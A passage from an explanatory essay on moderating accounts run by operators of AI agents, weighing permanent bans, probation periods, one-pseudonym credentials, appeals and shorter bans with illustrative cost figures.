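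Meta replied that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A 13% improvement would still leave 87 wrongful bans for every 100 before, and it would not help users whose appeals no person will read.

### Appeals, and shorter bans

The earlier illustrative figures can show how much appeals matter. An established account is worth 10 a day to its operator. Suppose that 1,000 honest operators join a platform, each would stay for another three years, and moderators wrongly ban ten of them:

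| System | Cost of probation | Loss from ten mistaken bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free new accounts, 30-day probation | 240,000 | 2,400 | 242,400 |
| One pseudonym per person, permanent bans, no appeals | 0 | 109,500 | 109,500 |
| The same, with appeals that reverse nine of the ten bans within a week | 0 | 11,580 | 11,580 |

These figures leave out the effort of getting a credential and the people who can't get one. Even without appeals, honest operators lose less in total with the credential than with probation. But the credential's losses all fall on the ten people who are permanently banned by mistake, who lose 10,950 each, whereas under probation every honest operator loses 240. Few people would think it fair for those ten to bear the whole loss. Appeals remove most of it, so a platform that makes accounts hard to replace should budget for people to review its bans.

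Banned offenders will appeal too. Finch could write a persuasive appeal for Dana in seconds, and with disposable accounts she could overwhelm the reviewers with hundreds of them. If each person has only one pseudonym, the platform can allow her one appeal per ban and have a person read it.

Narrow penalties also limit the damage from mistakes, but they deter less. If moderators stop Dana from publishing articles but let her link repairer continue, she loses only the benefit of publishing. That is probably enough to deter invented studies, since she wants to publish the articles. It would not be enough to deter someone who uses a harmless agent to build trust and another to abuse it.

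A platform can also reduce the harm from mistaken bans by making bans shorter. Permanent bans are common partly because offenders can easily cut them short by registering again. If Dana couldn't return early, she would lose 1,800 from a 180-day ban, more than seven times the 240 she loses under the 30-day probation. An innocent operator whose appeal failed would also lose 1,800 instead of 10,950.
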